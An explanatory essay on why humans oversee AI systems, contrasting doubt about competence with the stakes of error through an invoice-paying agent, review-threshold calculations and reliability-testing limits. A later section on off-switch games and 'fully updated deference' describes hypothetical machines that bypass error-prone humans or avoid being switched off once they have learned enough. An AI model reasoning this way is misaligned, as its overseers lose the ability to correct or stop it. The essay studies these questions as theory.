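# Two Reasons for Human Oversight of AI: Doubt About Competence and the Size of Possible Harm

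## Two reasons for keeping a human in the loop

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person can approve, correct, stop or later review what an AI system does. For example, a radiologist might correct a scan report that software drafted, or a programmer might click "allow" before a coding assistant deletes a file.

People who want human oversight usually argue either that the system may not be good enough or that an error might do too much damage. In conversation, they tend to express both as a single worry ("we can't trust it with that"), and the distinction matters little while a system is new and its task important. It starts to matter once the system has a good record, which is a reason to stop doubting its competence, because an error could still do as much damage as before.

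### What counts as oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues describe oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence what it does. That person might step in while the system runs, reverse a faulty decision or adjust the settings. On their account, an overseer who can only watch, or whose stop button doesn't work, is not effective.

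The strictest form of oversight keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action before it takes effect. Coding tools are the everyday example. *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that in one week of command-line sessions, Kiro, an Amazon coding tool, asked for permission before 15.8% of its agent's tool calls (steps such as running a command or editing a file), and users approved 97.1% of those requests. In 13.4% of sessions, the user had switched approvals off from the start. These figures don't show how many of the approved actions deserved approval, but they do show that users were interrupted many times for each request they refused.

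In a looser arrangement, the system acts without asking while a person monitors it and can stop it. One person can oversee far more actions this way, though some errors will take effect before anyone reacts. Review afterwards is looser still: someone inspects the finished work, reverses what they still can, and changes the system or the procedure so that the same error doesn't happen again.

An organisation can use several kinds of human oversight at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written partly in response to laws such as the European Union's AI Act, gives a hospital as an example. A radiologist corrects the AI-generated report for one patient. Other staff check results across many patients over days or weeks for signs that the system's performance is drifting, and may have it retrained.

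Sterz and colleagues take risk mitigation to be the main objective of human oversight, and Gaube and colleagues judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That seems like the right goal, but "risk" combines likelihood and severity, so someone who calls a system too risky to run unsupervised hasn't said which of the two is the problem.

### An agent that pays invoices

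Suppose a manufacturing company pays its suppliers using an AI agent, a system that carries out a task step by step with software tools rather than only answering questions. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, decides whether to pay, and sends the money from the company's bank account. It could make ordinary mistakes, such as paying the same invoice twice, misreading an amount, or accepting new bank details from a fraudster posing as a supplier.

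In the first month, nobody at the company knows how often the agent gets an invoice wrong. The vendor's demonstration went well, but it covered only 20 invoices, and an agent that gets one invoice in 20 wrong would get through 20 without a mistake more than a third of the time. So the head of finance has a clerk approve every payment, even $180 for printer paper. If she knew the agent was reliable, she would let it buy the paper alone, and the clerk's checks are partly her way of finding out.

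Two years later she does know. The agent has handled 100,000 invoices, and auditors who checked them all found that it got 100 wrong, or one in a thousand, which is better than the clerks did. No person approves invoices for printer paper any more. A few times a year, though, a $10 million invoice arrives for a new production line, and she still wants a person to look at it before the money leaves. She thinks highly of the agent, but she knows that sending $10 million to the wrong account could bankrupt the company.

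In the first month, she used uncertainty-based oversight. She required it because the system's competence was in doubt, so she would end it once she had enough good evidence that the system was competent. She uses stakes-based oversight for the $10 million invoices because of what could go wrong, however good the system's record is.

The example is slightly too simple. Invoices for $10 million are rare, so perhaps eight of the 100,000 were that large, and a good record on printer paper is weak evidence about a contract with staged payments and penalty clauses. Some of her caution in the second year may therefore still be doubt about the agent. But even if she knew that the agent errs on large invoices exactly as rarely as on small ones, she would still have a reason to check the $10 million invoice, because an error on it could lose far more money than an error on an invoice for printer paper.

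### Error probability, uncertainty and stakes

The two reasons depend on three quantities, which people ordinarily treat as one when they discuss whether a system is "safe enough" or "ready."

The error probability, *p*, is the chance that the system gets a given case wrong. It is defined for a given case because an average can hide large differences between cases. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a set of measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes an example. METR ran an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate of about half would be a poor guide to most of those tasks. Similarly, the invoice agent,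 with its error rate of one in a thousand, could be nearly perfect on domestic invoices and much worse on the few in foreign currencies.

Uncertainty about competence means not knowing the error probability. Either this uncertainty or a high error probability can occur without the other, though the two are easy to confuse. A company that knows its agent gets one invoice in a hundred wrong has a mediocre agent, but it is not uncertain about the agent's competence.

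Compare that mediocre agent, known to get 1% of invoices wrong, with a new one that, as far as anyone can tell, is equally likely to be flawless or to get 2% wrong. The chance of an error on the next payment is 1% for both, but checking the new agent's work is more informative. Another 500 invoices from the mediocre agent would contain about five errors and reveal little new about its error rate. Another 500 from the new agent would almost certainly show whether it is flawless, because an agent with a 2% error rate would process 500 invoices without a mistake less than once in 20,000 tries. Doubt therefore makes checking worthwhile, even though it makes the next payment no riskier than a known 1% error rate would, and oversight based on doubt naturally ends once the checks have resolved it.

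The stakes, *L*, are the size of the loss if an error takes effect, which depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. If a company pays a supplier of 20 years twice, it can recover the money with a phone call, but if it sends the same sum to a fraudster, the money may be gone by the afternoon.

Testing reduces the uncertainty about an agent's error probability, but measuring a very low error rate accurately takes a lot of testing. METR publishes results at 50% and 80% reliability but not at 99%, partly because an accurate figure for 99% would require many more tasks. Testing lowers the error probability itself only when it leads developers to a fault that they then repair, which it often does. But the repaired agent is to some extent a new agent, and the good record comes from tests of its predecessor, so an improvement can increase the uncertainty again for a while.

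Testing or improving the agent doesn't change the stakes, because the invoice is still for $10 million. The company can reduce the stakes by changing the payment. It could pay in ten instalments, arrange with its bank for a 48-hour hold during which it can recall a transfer, or take out insurance. These measures would work equally well with a bad agent.

As far as errors go, the stakes alone give no reason for review, because an agent that never erred could pay $10 million as safely as $180. The decision whether to review therefore depends on both reasons, and roughly on whether the error probability multiplied by the stakes exceeds the cost of a review. The reasons are still distinct because different events weaken them, so anyone deciding when a review requirement should lapse needs to know which event to wait for.

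### What would end the rule?

An oversight rule's exit condition is the stated evidence or event that would relax or end the requirement. Asking what a rule's exit condition is, if it has one, often reveals more about the reason for the rule than asking for the reason directly, since almost everyone will answer "safety".

The head of finance might write two rules. The first requires a clerk to approve every payment until an audit of 5,000 invoices finds no more than five errors. The second requires the head of finance to personally approve every payment above $1 million.

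The clerk's rule is uncertainty-based oversight because it specifies when the oversight can end, and that condition depends on the agent. But the company can resolve its doubt about the agent and still need the clerk. If the audit finds 150 errors, the company learns that its agent gets about 3% of invoices wrong, and the clerk stays because the agent is known to be bad. The company then needs a better agent, since more auditing won't help.

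The $1 million rule has no exit condition, and no audit result would obviously provide one. The head of finance could see another year of excellent results, agree with every figure, and still keep the rule, which shows that it is stakes-based. She might well raise the limit or drop it if the bank introduced the 48-hour hold, or if the company grew until $1 million was a trivial sum, but neither of those events depends on the agent's record.

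Sometimes nothing would end the rule, even if the agent could not make errors and the company could easily absorb the loss. Then the rule probably rests on a reason unrelated to error, such as wanting a named person to answer for the payment.

The hard cases in practice are rules that have several supporters and no stated exit condition. Suppose the company had decided only that "a human approves all payments". The operations manager voted for this because the agent was new, and the head of finance because of the $10 million invoices. They seem to agree for two years, until the good audit arrives. He then proposes dropping the rule because the agent has proved itself, and she replies that nothing relevant has changed. He may well think she is changing her criteria, and she may think he has forgotten what the rule was for. Both are being consistent, but they never agreed on a reason for the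 rule, and its wording didn't reveal this. If they had discussed their reasons at the start, they would probably have written a temporary rule for all payments and a standing rule for the largest.

### The distinction in automation research

Researchers who study how people work with automated machines separated reliability from consequences long before AI agents existed. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out a framework for deciding how far to automate each of four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set each one anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. For the invoice agent, the four functions would be reading the invoice, matching it to the order, deciding to pay and sending the money. The company could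 sensibly automate all of the reading while keeping a person at the last step.

Parasuraman and colleagues propose primary and secondary criteria for choosing the degree of automation. The primary criteria concern how automation affects the performance of the people who work with it, because it changes human activity and can place new coordination demands on the operator instead of just taking work away. The secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and, separately, the severity of the consequences of its decisions and actions, so a designer can record that a system does very well on one and badly on the other. In its second year, the invoice agent has excellent reliability, but the consequences for a handful of payments are severe.

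The distinction between the two reasons matters in practice now that AI agents carry out long tasks alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Approving every step of a week's work would use up much of the time the agent saves, so people will drop some approvals. A longer track record is a good reason to drop approvals that exist because of doubt about the agent's competence, but a much weaker reason to drop those that exist because of the size of the possible harm.

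## How error probability and harm combine in the decision to review

The head of finance no longer requires human approval for a $180 order of printer paper but still requires it for a $10 million invoice. At some amount between the two, a human check saves, on average, just as much as it costs. A short calculation finds that amount and shows how the error probability and the stakes each affect the decision.

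### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a clerk can look at one payment before the money leaves. The agent has got this payment wrong with probability *p*. If it has, the clerk notices and stops the payment with probability *d*, the catch rate, so the chance that the review stops an error is *p* × *d*. A stopped error saves the company *L*. The review therefore prevents an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, and it costs *c* in the clerk's time whether or not anything is wrong. It is worth doing when

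*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *d* × *L* gives the review threshold, the error probability above which a review is worth its cost:

*p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*)

Suppose a review costs $5 and the clerk catches 60% of errors. If an error would cost $1,000, the threshold is 5 / (0.6 × 1,000), or about 0.83%, which is one error in 120 invoices. If an error would cost $10 million, or 10,000 times as much, the threshold is 10,000 times lower, at about 0.00008%, or one error in 1.2 million invoices.

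The agent's measured error rate was one in a thousand. At that rate, a $5 review does the following:

| Loss if an error takes effect | Review threshold | Expected loss that one review prevents at *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| $180 | 4.6% | $0.11 |
| $1,000 | 0.83% | $0.60 |
| $10,000 | 0.083% | $6 |
| $10 million | 0.00008% | $6,000 |

Review is worth its cost when the possible loss exceeds about $8,300. This figure can't be compared directly with the head of finance's $1 million limit, because her limit applies to the invoice amount and *L* is the loss. If the company usually recovers nine-tenths of a misdirected payment, review becomes worthwhile at an invoice of $83,000. If her own time also raises the cost of each review from $5 to $200, that threshold rises to $3.3 million. Her limit may therefore be about right, and the calculation shows which facts she would need to defend it.

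So far the clerk can only help. In reality he will sometimes stop a payment that was correct. Call the chance of this *f*, and the cost of each wrong override *K*. The payment is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so the condition becomes

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*

and the threshold rises to (*c* + *f* × *K*) / (*d* × *L* + *f* × *K*). If the clerk wrongly stops one correct payment in 100, and each mistake costs $200 in late fees and apologetic phone calls, the threshold for a $1,000 loss goes from 0.83% to 1.16%. That is a modest change. For the $10 million payment the change is large, because holding it up for no reason might delay a production line and cost $50,000. The threshold there goes from one error in 1.2 million to about one in 12,000. The agent, at one in 1,000, still needs the check, but by a much smaller margin than the simple formula gave.

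When the loss from a wrong override grows with the payment, raising the stakes eventually stops lowering the threshold, because the reviewer's own reliability sets a floor. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives a formula for the extreme case, in which the reviewer replaces the answer instead of checking it, so a wrong override does as much harm as an original error. Shaikh, an independent researcher, studied a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through. The larger model answers correctly with probability *q*, and handing over has a cost *c*. At the last step, the small model should hand over if its own chance of being right is below *q* − *c*/*L*. This is the same rule as above, applied to a reviewer who replaces the answer.

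As *L* grows, *c*/*L* approaches zero, and the choice depends only on whether the person or the agent is more likely to be right. A clerk who processes each invoice from scratch and errs once in 200 should not take over from an agent that errs once in 1,000, even when $10 million is at stake. It could still be well worth paying the same clerk $5 to check the agent's work.

### What the stakes can't do alone

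In this model, the stakes alone never justify a review, because if *p* is zero, *p* × *d* × *L* is zero for any *L*. The stakes determine how small *p* must be before the reviews can stop.

Most stakes-based oversight remains justified in practice, even though this seems to undermine the idea that it should apply whatever the system's record. *p* has to cover every way the payment could be wrong, including a forged invoice that the agent processed correctly, and nobody can show that this probability is zero. To justify skipping review of a $10 million payment, a company would have to show that *p* is below one in 1.2 million (or one in 12,000, counting wrong overrides). A company that receives a few such invoices a year can't show this by counting successes. A rule that applies "whatever the record" therefore rests on a judgement that no record the agent could plausibly build would bring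 *p* below the threshold. That judgement might be wrong, and anyone who makes it should be able to state the threshold.

The result also depends on comparing expected losses, and some decision rules give more weight to the worst case.

### A known 1% and a doubtful 1%

The formula can quantify the earlier contrast between a known error rate and a doubtful one, although it contains a single *p* and so has no obvious place for doubt about *p*. Suppose System A is known to err in exactly 1% of cases. System B has a 90% chance of never erring and a 10% chance of erring in a tenth of cases, so its average error probability is 0.1 × 0.1, which is also 1%.

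For one $1,000 payment, the contrast makes no difference to the decision to review, because reviewing either system's work prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $6, just above the $5 cost.

Suppose each system handles 50 cases and an auditor confirms that all 50 were right. This is unremarkable for A, whose error probability stays at 1%. It is strong evidence that B is not the bad kind, because a system that errs in a tenth of cases gets 50 in a row right with probability 0.9 to the power of 50, about 0.5%. The chance that B is the bad kind therefore falls from 10% to about 0.06%, and its average error probability falls to a tenth of that, about 0.006%. Reviewing the next $1,000 payment now prevents an expected loss of three cents for B and still $6 for A, so review can end for B but not for A.

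At $10 million the 50 cases aren't enough for B either, since a review would still prevent an expected loss of about $340.

A single error among the 50 would instead have proved that B is the bad kind, so reviewing each later $1,000 payment would be worth $60.

If the company reviews every $1,000 payment, A and B each cost it $9 per payment on average: $5 for the clerk and $4 for the errors he misses. If the company could find out which kind B is, then nine times out of ten it would stop reviewing and lose nothing. One time in ten it would keep reviewing, at a cost of $45 per payment. The average cost would be $4.50, half of what it pays while in doubt. The company can't save money this way with A, because there is nothing to find out about it.

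Two features of the example make B look better than it should. First, the example relies on the auditor. If the company knows only that its clerk, who misses 40% of errors, found none in 50 reviews, B's average error rate falls to about 0.05% instead of 0.006%. Second, the example assumes B is either perfect or terrible. Real doubt includes possibilities such as an error rate of 0.1%. A system with that rate gets 50 cases in a row right 95% of the time, so 50 successes are little evidence against that possibility.

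### Chow's rule and its descendants

Engineers worked out a version of the review threshold long before there were AI agents to supervise. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) concerned pattern recognition systems, such as a machine that reads handwritten digits. Such a machine can make fewer errors if it refuses more cases and leaves them to someone else. Chow gave the best rule for when to refuse and showed how to calculate the error rate from the pattern of refusals.

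*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in its modern form. If an error has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of *c*, the machine should answer only when the probability of its most likely answer is above 1 − *c*. For example, if the loss from a refusal is a tenth of the loss from an error, the machine answers only when it is more than 90% sure. In the notation of the invoice example, it refuses when *p* reaches *c*/*L*, which is the review threshold with a catch rate of 100%.

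*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) limits *c* to less than half the cost of an error, so that a machine always refuses when it is more likely to be wrong than right. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) lets errors differ in size, and the machine refuses when its expected loss on a case exceeds the cost of refusing. The machine can then treat a $180 invoice and a $10 million invoice differently even when it is equally confident about both.

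Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each refusal, regardless of what happens next. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that this amounts to assuming that whoever takes over is always right. Research on "learning to defer" drops the assumption and trains a system to hand cases to a particular expert who also makes mistakes. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) criticised an earlier method that trained the classifier without regard to the expert and only afterwards compared how confident each was. If the agent and the clerk both struggle with invoices in Polish, sending those to the clerk gains little, and it may be better to train the agent on the invoices that the clerk can't read. This research is still closely linked to Chow's rule, and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026)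 proves that one of its deferral rules is equivalent to Chow's.

All these rules are optimal only if the probabilities used in them are right, and language models are poor at estimating their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan, and let each model either act on its answer or pass the case to a human. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one set of loan decisions and 27 too high on one set of toxic comments.

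The models also differed in how accurate they had to be before they acted in most cases. Some did so once their accuracy was above roughly 54%, while others still declined to act in most cases at 90%. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking, which by Chow's rule means acting only above 75% accuracy. The prompt also included an accuracy figure for each case. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, made the right choice between acting and asking 62% of the time without being told this ratio, 64% when told it, and 79% when it could also reason at length. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it was right essentially every time, even on a kind of decision left out of the training. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the trained model made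 up its own figures and fell to about 84%. A small model can therefore learn to apply the threshold, but someone still has to supply a trustworthy *p*.

### Irreversible actions and the value of waiting

If nobody can undo a loss, *L* is larger, and the review threshold falls. Economists have identified a second effect of irreversibility, separate from the size of the loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when its worth is uncertain. Developing it now rules out preserving it later, but waiting leaves both choices open. If people will learn more about its worth in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

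Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give the example of a wild relative of corn that turned up in a remote part of Mexico slated for development. Unlike corn, it grows back every year without replanting. They estimated that a successful hybrid of the two could save American farmers around $4 billion a year. Anyone who had cleared the land a few years earlier would have destroyed the plant without knowing it was there.

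The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, sets out the calculation for a forest. Preserving the forest throughout is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while waiting and then clearing it is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing today to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting is worth 230, because the owner can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. Clearing the forest today therefore has to be worth more than 230 to be the best choice, rather than the 190 it would have to exceed if the only alternative were committing today to preserve it.

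The extra 40 depends on uncertainty about the forest's worth, an irreversible action, and a prospect of learning more. People who argue that a human must approve every irreversible action often leave out the last condition. The OECD says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved.

Suppose a $10 million invoice arrives with new bank details, and there is a 1% chance that the account is a fraudster's. Holding the payment for two days costs about $3,000 in interest. If a phone call to the supplier will settle the question in that time, the hold prevents an expected loss of $100,000. If the supplier's office is closed all week and nobody else can confirm the account, the company spends $3,000 and learns nothing. If the bank could recall the money at any point in those two days, the company could pay now and call afterwards.

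Relaxing oversight can be hard to reverse. Once the company dismisses its clerks, it can't easily return to human approval if the agent performs badly. Keeping the clerks for another year therefore has option value if the company will learn something about the agent in that time. It would learn more about system B. It already knows system A's error rate, so waiting to learn more about A has no option value, although each review still provides information about the payment being reviewed.

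Arrow and Fisher's result applied to all-or-nothing choices, but most companies would hand over payments in steps. Later economists derived conditions under which the preference for flexibility still holds when a decision can be made by degrees, and some argued that it disappears whenever those conditions aren't met. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, showed that two of the conditions are sufficient for the effect but not necessary. They concluded that it holds widely and doesn't depend on the decision-maker being averse to risk. But in work on Costa Rican forests cited by the OECD, option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forest was worth to other countries.

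Delay can also do irreversible damage. The OECD's example is climate change, where waiting for better science avoids spending money that could not be recovered but lets warming continue. Similarly, if an AI system detects a theft from a bank account but must wait for a person to approve a freeze, the money may be gone by then, even though the freeze could have been reversed.

### A machine's own reason to accept correction

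The review rule is for a person deciding whether to check a machine. Some AI safety researchers have instead asked when a machine that could avoid the check would have reason to accept it.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled a robot that tries to do what a human wants but isn't certain what that is. The robot can take a proposed action immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot and the human assign the same value to each outcome, and the robot being off has a value of zero.

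Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that its human overseer would value the action at +10 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −20. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If she knows what she values and always chooses accordingly, waiting is worth 7 on average, because she will allow the good action and stop the bad one. The robot therefore gains 6 by waiting, which is the product of the 30% chance of error, the 100% catch rate and the loss of 20, with nothing subtracted for the review itself.

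If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, waiting gains only 0.2, and if it becomes certain, waiting gains nothing. A certain robot therefore does equally well by acting or by consulting a perfectly rational human, but any chance that she will make an error gives it a reason to bypass her. For example, if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10 and she would wrongly switch it off 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot which is certain of her preferences should wait only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a different model, where a machine without uncertainty never does best by deferring to an error-prone human.

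People would sometimes want a robot that doesn't let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They also found that designers can't solve the problem of robots resisting being switched off by making them as unsure as possible, since a robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use to them.

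The human in the original game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that the robot had less reason to defer, even to a perfectly rational human. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the user knows which version she has. Running old code on the new system does little harm, but running new code on the old system crashes the computer. The pair scores 1 on average if the assistant always asks first, and 1.75 if it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking. An assistant with exactly the user's goals should therefore sometimes act without asking. More generally, an AI that observes everything the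 human observes never needs to defer.

### Fully updated deference

In the game described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her choice at the off switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and critics have made it a central objection.

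Suppose a machine defers to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. It would usually do better by watching them until it has learned that too. Once it has taken in all the evidence it can get, it has no reason to defer, and a machine that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off in the meantime. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a dispute between the institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley group led by Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's designers.

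This may be harmless if the machine ends up with the right idea of what people want. It becomes a problem if the machine's designers specified the range of possible goals badly. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. With more evidence, it would learn the colour but still make the paperclips. It would treat an attempt to switch it off as, at most, information about the colour.

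It doesn't help to make human behaviour so uninformative that the machine can never finish learning. The machine deferred because human choices were a good guide to the goal, which also means it can learn from them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether designers can specify the machine's initial uncertainty well enough for it to learn the right goal. Designers who can do this hardly need the off switch, but otherwise the machine's uncertainty won't reliably preserve the switch.

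In these models the machine is uncertain about what people want, whereas uncertainty-based oversight rests on the overseer's doubt about whether the machine is any good. The two can move in opposite directions. A machine might become sure of its goal within a week, rightly or wrongly, while its owners still have no idea whether the goal is the right one. Its reason to accept correction would then be weakest, though their reason to correct it would be as strong as ever. A machine's no longer asking for guidance is therefore poor evidence that it needs no more checking.

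### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) offers a more recent model in which both sides choose and deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about human wishes. It adds a control layer to an agent whose behaviour is already fixed. At each step, the layer either lets the agent act ("play") or defers to the human ("ask"), while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. She can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati don't let her override an AI that plays because they want to represent settings where forced intervention would be too costly or impossible.

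The main theorem is that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing, the human can't lose by it. This requires the game to be a "potential game", in which one shared function tracks what each player gains by changing its own strategy. It also requires that the human not benefit merely from being asked. The simplest way to meet both requirements is to give the players the same reward, but then the theorem is nearly trivial, because whatever benefits one benefits the other.

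The shared reward that Overman and Bayati use subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action, which represents the stakes, and penalties for asking and overseeing, which represent the burden of review. In one test, a simulated agent crossed a grid on which lava had appeared after its training. Each violation subtracted 50 from the reward, and asking and overseeing subtracted 0.1 each. If only the next step is considered, a check that always prevents a violation is therefore worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above 0.4%. The simulated human knew nothing about the route and could only substitute a random action that avoided the lava. Even so, violations fell from about 15% to zero during further training, with the agent asking and the human overseeing on about 28% of steps.

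The second test used scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email and payment services on vague instructions. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI and the human. The AI asked 99.4% of the time at steps the researchers had marked as risky and 3.9% of the time at safe ones. This result shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but it doesn't show how a person would behave.

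In this game, the AI has a reason to ask as long as the underlying agent might do something unsafe and the penalty for that outweighs the downside of asking, even as the AI learns what people want. At a step where the agent can't go wrong, asking has only a downside, as in the review rule when *p* is zero. The weakness is that a person has to list the unsafe actions. If the designer forgets one, it carries no penalty, so the players would learn to let it through unchecked, however much damage it did.

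## How much evidence high stakes demand

A $5 check on a $10 million payment is worth its cost unless the agent gets fewer than one in 1.2 million such payments wrong. An agent could be that reliable without its owners being able to know it. The two reasons for oversight are therefore connected, because high stakes can require an error probability smaller than any feasible test could show.

### The rule of three

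Suppose an auditor confirms that an agent handled *n* invoices in a row correctly. The agent may still have a fault that none of them happened to trigger. If it errs on each invoice with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets through all *n* without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

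(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error probability after *n* cases without a failure is about 3/*n*. For example, the vendor's demonstration on 20 invoices did not rule out error rates up to about 14% (the approximation gives 15%).

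So the number of clean cases the company needs to show that *p* is below a review threshold is about three divided by that threshold. For a possible loss of $1,000, the threshold was one error in 120, so 360 clean cases are enough. For a possible loss of $10 million, the company needs 3.6 million clean cases, or about 36,000 under the more lenient threshold that counts the clerk's wrong overrides.

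The company handles about 50,000 invoices a year, so it could collect 360 clean cases in three days. Collecting 3.6 million would take 72 years, assuming that orders for printer paper count as evidence about contracts for production lines. If only $10 million invoices count, and four arrive each year, collecting that many would take 900,000 years, or 9,000 years under the lenient threshold.

One error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* and the number of cases needed to 5.7 million. The company's present agent has already made 100 errors in 100,000 invoices, so more auditing would only confirm that it is above the threshold. A much better successor would have to handle 3.6 million cases without an error to show that it is below the threshold.

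The rule of three is a little stricter than the review rule, which uses a best estimate of *p* rather than an upper bound. Someone who first thought every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would estimate *p* at about 1/*n* after *n* clean cases, and could stop after 1.2 million, which would still take 24 years.

### Ultra-reliable software and driverless cars

A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it exactly would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They also show that an observer with no prior opinion of the software, after watching it run for any period without a failure, should give even odds that it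 will run for another period of the same length without one. To give even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch the software run that long without one, which would take about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. If a system fails on one 10-hour flight in a billion, testers with a single copy would wait over 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

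Testing still takes too long when faults are repaired as they appear. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and estimated that, for one of them, testers would have had to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Faults that cause frequent errors appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

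*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applies the best-known version of the calculation to driverless cars. It uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in about seven weeks, but the company would have to put all those cars on public roads before it had the evidence meant to inform that decision.

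The requirement isn't always this strict. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

Butler and Finelli also found an exception that may cover the invoice agent. A system needs far less testing time if it receives inputs rarely but testers can run it quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while a system that handles one input a day needs 1.3 years. A $10 million invoice arrives about once every three months, but the company could test its agent on synthetic ones all day. If each took a minute, 100 copies of the agent could process 3.6 million in 25 days.

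Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence is then limited by whether the test set-up can be trusted, including the "oracle" that decides whether each answer was right. To test the invoice company's agent this way, someone would have to produce 3.6 million realistic invoices, including kinds of fraud that no one has tried yet, and grade the agent's answers with fewer than one mistake per 1.2 million.

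### Strong assumptions in place of tests

Some systems appear to need far less evidence. System B had a 90% chance of never erring and a 10% chance of erring in a tenth of cases. After 91 cases without an error, its average error probability falls below one in 1.2 million, so a company that accepts this description of B could stop reviewing its $10 million payments.

The 91 cases provide less evidence than 3.6 million would. They show that B probably doesn't err in a tenth of cases. That is enough only because the description rules out in advance every error rate between zero and 10%. An agent that errs once in a thousand cases would have a 91% chance of getting through 91 of them without a mistake, and each $10 million payment it made unreviewed would carry an expected loss of $10,000. The remaining risk is that the description's assumption about B's error rate is wrong, and testing B a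 few more times won't reveal that.

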